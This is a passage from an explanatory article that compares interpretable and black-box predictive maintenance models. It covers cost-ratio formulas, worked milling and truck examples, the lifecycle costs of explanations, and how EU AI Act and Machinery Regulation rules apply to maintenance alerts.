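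They then simulated 300 lifetimes to study estimates of remaining useful life. They added random errors to produce two sets of predictions, with small errors for a black-box model and larger ones for an interpretable model. A component counted as "fail" if its life was under 14 days. They chose this window to suit a plant that reviews its forecasts every week and schedules repairs for the following week.

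At a cost ratio of 0.5, the interpretable model matched the black box only if explanations cut maintenance costs by 37% (α = 0.63). If explanations cut costs by 54%, the model beat even a perfect predictor without explanations. Below a cost ratio of 0.22, no explanation could make it match the black box.

This lower limit exists because an explanation can at best make maintenance free, and it does nothing about the failures a model misses. If the black box catches TP₁ failures and the interpretable model catches TP₂, setting α to zero in their formula shows that the interpretable model cannot catch up when

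$$c < \frac{TP_1 - TP_2}{TP_1 + FP_1}$$

The right side is the number of extra failures the black box catches, divided by its total alerts. When repairs are cheap compared with failures, a few extra missed failures cost more than the plant's whole maintenance bill.

The figures of 37% and 0.22 apply to this simulation, not to any real plant. The researchers chose the size of both models' errors, and they calculated the α the interpretable model would need but did not observe one. Their paper contains no case in which an explanation made a repair cheaper. A plant can still use the formulas to work out what it would have to measure.

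### A worked example with the milling counts

The counts can come from Su and Tseng's milling test, which contained 68 failures. If a failure costs 10,000 and a repair costs 1,000 (a cost ratio of 0.1), and every alert comes early enough to prevent the failure, a perfect predictor would save 68 × 9,000 = 612,000. The milling data do not show that alerts come this early.

XGBoost's published precision and accuracy conflict, so the table gives both possible counts of its false alarms. The more likely count is 74. The two interpretable models are hypothetical.

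| Model | Caught | False alarms | Saving | Share of 612,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, from its precision | 58 | 74 | 448,000 | 73% |
| XGBoost, from its accuracy | 58 | 34 | 488,000 | 80% |
| Random forest | 57 | 33 | 480,000 | 78% |
| Interpretable model A | 52 | 40 | 428,000 | 70% |
| Interpretable model B | 48 | 40 | 392,000 | 64% |

Model A's saving with explanations is 52 × 10,000 − 92 × 1,000 × α, or 520,000 − 92,000α. Setting this equal to an ensemble's saving gives the α that model A needs, and the same calculation works for model B:

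| Ensemble to match | α needed by model A | α needed by model B |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost with 74 false alarms | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Random forest | 0.43 | 0 |
| XGBoost with 34 false alarms | 0.35 | Impossible |

Model A's estimated cut in maintenance costs therefore rises from 22% to 65% if one doubtful published figure is wrong. Engineers should establish their own false-alarm counts before they debate explanations.

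The forest is the fairer comparison, since a plant would choose it over an XGBoost model with 74 false alarms. To match it, model A's explanations would have to reduce the cost of a repair from 1,000 to 435, which is implausible. An explanation can shorten the search for the fault, but it cannot reduce the price of the replacement part. If diagnosis accounts for 300 of the 1,000, a repair would still cost at least 700 (α = 0.7), even if the explanation removed all the diagnostic work.

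Hughes and colleagues apply the factor α only to the interpretable model, but the forest can have explanations too. If SHAP values reduced the forest's repair costs by 10%, its saving would rise to 489,000, and model A would need an α of 0.34 instead of 0.43.

This assumes a gap of five failures, which is larger than benchmarks usually find between an EBM and boosted trees. An interpretable model that caught 56 failures with 33 false alarms would match the unexplained forest if it cut maintenance costs by 10%. A plant with a gap that small needs only modest assumptions to justify choosing the interpretable model.

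The cost ratio matters as much as the gap. If a failure cost only 2,000, model A could match the forest with a 13% cut, but the forest's saving would be just 24,000. Explanations can most easily make up for lost accuracy when little money is at stake.

Hughes and colleagues also warn that the share of failures in the test data must match the share in service. In the milling test, where 3.4% of operations failed, the forest's precision is 63%. If only 1% failed and the forest made errors at the same rates, its precision would drop to about 33%, and every figure in the tables would change.

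### When a false alarm costs only an inspection

Most workshops look at a machine before they repair it. Hughes and colleagues allow for this with a second factor, λ, the cost of an inspection as a fraction of the cost of maintenance. A model then pays when

$$\frac{m}{f} < \frac{TP}{TP + \lambda \, FP}$$

They use the stricter condition for their main results to avoid guessing how a plant works. But whether a system is worth having can depend on this. With the same prices as before, the truck model's 128 correct alerts and 3,147 false ones would lose almost 2 million if every alert led to a full repair. If a false alarm cost only an inspection at 200 (λ = 0.2), the model would save about 523,000. Inspecting all 5,045 trucks without a model would save about 297,000, so the model would add about 225,000.

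On the milling counts, an inspection cost of 200 raises XGBoost's saving to 507,200, assuming 74 false alarms, and the forest's to 506,400. XGBoost's extra false alarms no longer matter much, and the two ensembles save practically the same amount.

In this example, cheap inspections make it harder for explanations to make up for missed failures, although Hughes and colleagues expect them to help the interpretable model relative to a stronger predictor with fewer false alarms. Model A's gap to the forest narrows from 52,000 to 46,400, but its maintenance bill, the only cost an explanation can reduce, shrinks more, from 92,000 to 60,000. To match the forest, model A would now need an α of 0.23 instead of 0.43, and model B could not match it at all.

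They also change the value of a useful explanation. Suppose an explanation let mechanics dismiss half of the false truck alerts without inspecting the trucks or missing a real failure. That would save about 315,000, compared with 3,300 for the forest's few false alarms on the milling machine. But each real failure that a mechanic wrongly dismissed would cost 9,000, as much as 45 inspections.

### The share of alerts that technicians act on

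The framework assumes that technicians act on every alert. The extension that follows is not part of Hughes and colleagues' paper. If technicians act on a share *s* of alerts and cannot tell the real ones from the false ones, then

$$\text{saving} = s \times \bigl[\,TP\,(f - \alpha m) - FP \cdot \alpha m\,\bigr]$$

With full repairs and no explanations, the forest saves 240,000 if technicians act on half of its alerts and 288,000 if they act on 60%. That gain of 48,000 is larger than the 45,000 the plant would save by making all maintenance free at the 50% rate. In this example, the strongest argument for explanations is that they get technicians to open the machine, and cheaper repairs matter much less.

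Models that cannot match the forest through cheaper repairs could still do so if technicians acted on a larger share of their alerts. If technicians acted on 50% of the forest's alerts, they would need to act on 56% of Model A's or 61% of Model B's for that model to match the forest.

Field trials are lacking and the average benefit in experiments is small, so a plant that puts ten percentage points into this formula is making an assumption, just as Hughes and colleagues do with α. The plant may also be able to raise the share in other ways, such as combining repeated alerts into one message.

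Following up more alerts helps only if doing so saves money on average. On the truck counts, if every alert followed up leads to a full repair, each one loses money on average, so raising the follow-up rate from 50% to 60% would increase the loss by a fifth.

### Costs outside the formula

Hughes and colleagues point out that a large investment also needs an account of costs over the system's whole life. Explanations add at least five kinds. The amounts below are invented, with an engineer at 600 a day and a technician at 60 an hour:

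| Cost | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering time | 20 days to link sensors to parts, write the texts, and build and test the display | 12,000 once |
| Reading time | Five minutes per alert | 5 per alert |
| Computing | A fraction of a second per alert for SHAP, or some seconds for a language model's text | Close to zero |
| Upkeep after retraining | One day a month to check that rankings, texts and thresholds still fit the new model | 7,200 a year |
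| Confidence in a wrong explanation | The technician repairs the wrong part and the machine fails anyway | 10,000 per failure |

If explanations cut the cost of each repair by 10%, each alert would save 100, or 95 after subtracting the cost of the time spent reading the explanation. Engineering and upkeep cost 19,200 in the first year, so the plant would need about 200 alerts to recover that. With 30 alerts a month, it would end the year about 15,000 ahead.

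Two failures caused by wrong explanations would more than cancel that gain. When an alert is correct but its explanation sends the technician to the wrong part, the plant pays for a useless repair and then for the breakdown. One such mistake costs as much as the explanations save on about 105 alerts. This is the strongest financial reason to check explanations before technicians see them, and to name the suspected component only when past repairs support it.

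Reading time matters mainly when precision is low. Five minutes on each of the 3,275 truck alerts adds up to 273 hours, most of it spent on false alarms.

Engineers using an interpretable model do not need to test whether a separate explanation matches it, but they still have to read its curves after each retraining and turn them into instructions a technician can use.

### What European law requires

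For some systems, the law partly determines how much interpretability is needed. The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems classed as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires designs that help overseers understand a system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Neither article prescribes a particular technique, such as SHAP or an interpretable model. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them, but it excludes critical infrastructure and does not entitle a technician to the reasons behind an alert.

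Most predictive maintenance systems probably fall outside the high-risk class. An AI system inside a regulated product, such as a lift, is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product must undergo an outside assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems that serve only goals such as performance or service efficiency do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An alert that helps a factory avoid an unplanned stop would normally count as serving efficiency.

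An alert about worn brakes is different. The examples of safety functions in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include detecting a need for maintenance where neglect may harm people or property. The Commission published this non-binding draft on 19 May 2026, before the new definition took effect, but both the old and new definitions rest on intended purpose, so the example probably still holds.

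Safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity can also be high-risk. But the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists two predictive maintenance systems that are not. The first forecasts maintenance for road infrastructure and is one of several precautions. The second monitors gas pipelines, where existing safety systems keep working independently of it.

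According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft guidelines, detecting maintenance needs counts as a safety function if leaving them unaddressed may directly compromise the infrastructure's physical integrity. The classification probably depends on whether other safeguards would still work if the alert failed. An operator that relies on the alert as its only warning should expect the stricter rules.

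The AI Act treats machinery separately, which matters for most factories. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the section of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes that their real effect will depend on their precise content.

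The Machinery Regulation also requires makers of machines with self-evolving behaviour to enable each machine, where relevant, to tell operators what it is going to do and why. This duty concerns planned actions, so it would not normally cover a forecast that a bearing will wear out.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object to the gap until August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a person, leaving no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Manufacturers may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished harmonised standard for high-risk systems,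 which covers quality management. EUROGIP points out that the general health and safety requirements for machines still apply during the gap.

The dates now in force are:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to support staff's AI literacy, which the 2026 amendment reworded |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, replacing the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, including critical infrastructure |
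| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, and the latest date for the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

As of December 2026, the AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet require anyone to explain a maintenance alert. The Act's literacy duty does apply, to ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones. A plant that uses AI alerts must take measures to develop its technicians' understanding of them, though it need not guarantee any particular level. Training on what an alert's precision means would be a sensible start.

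The high-risk rules generally apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. If an alert system is a safety component, a water company that installs it in 2026 and replaces its tree ensemble with a different kind of model in 2029 could bring it under the rules. The company would benefit from asking its supplier now to include the evidence behind each alert, because adding it later means repeating the engineering work.
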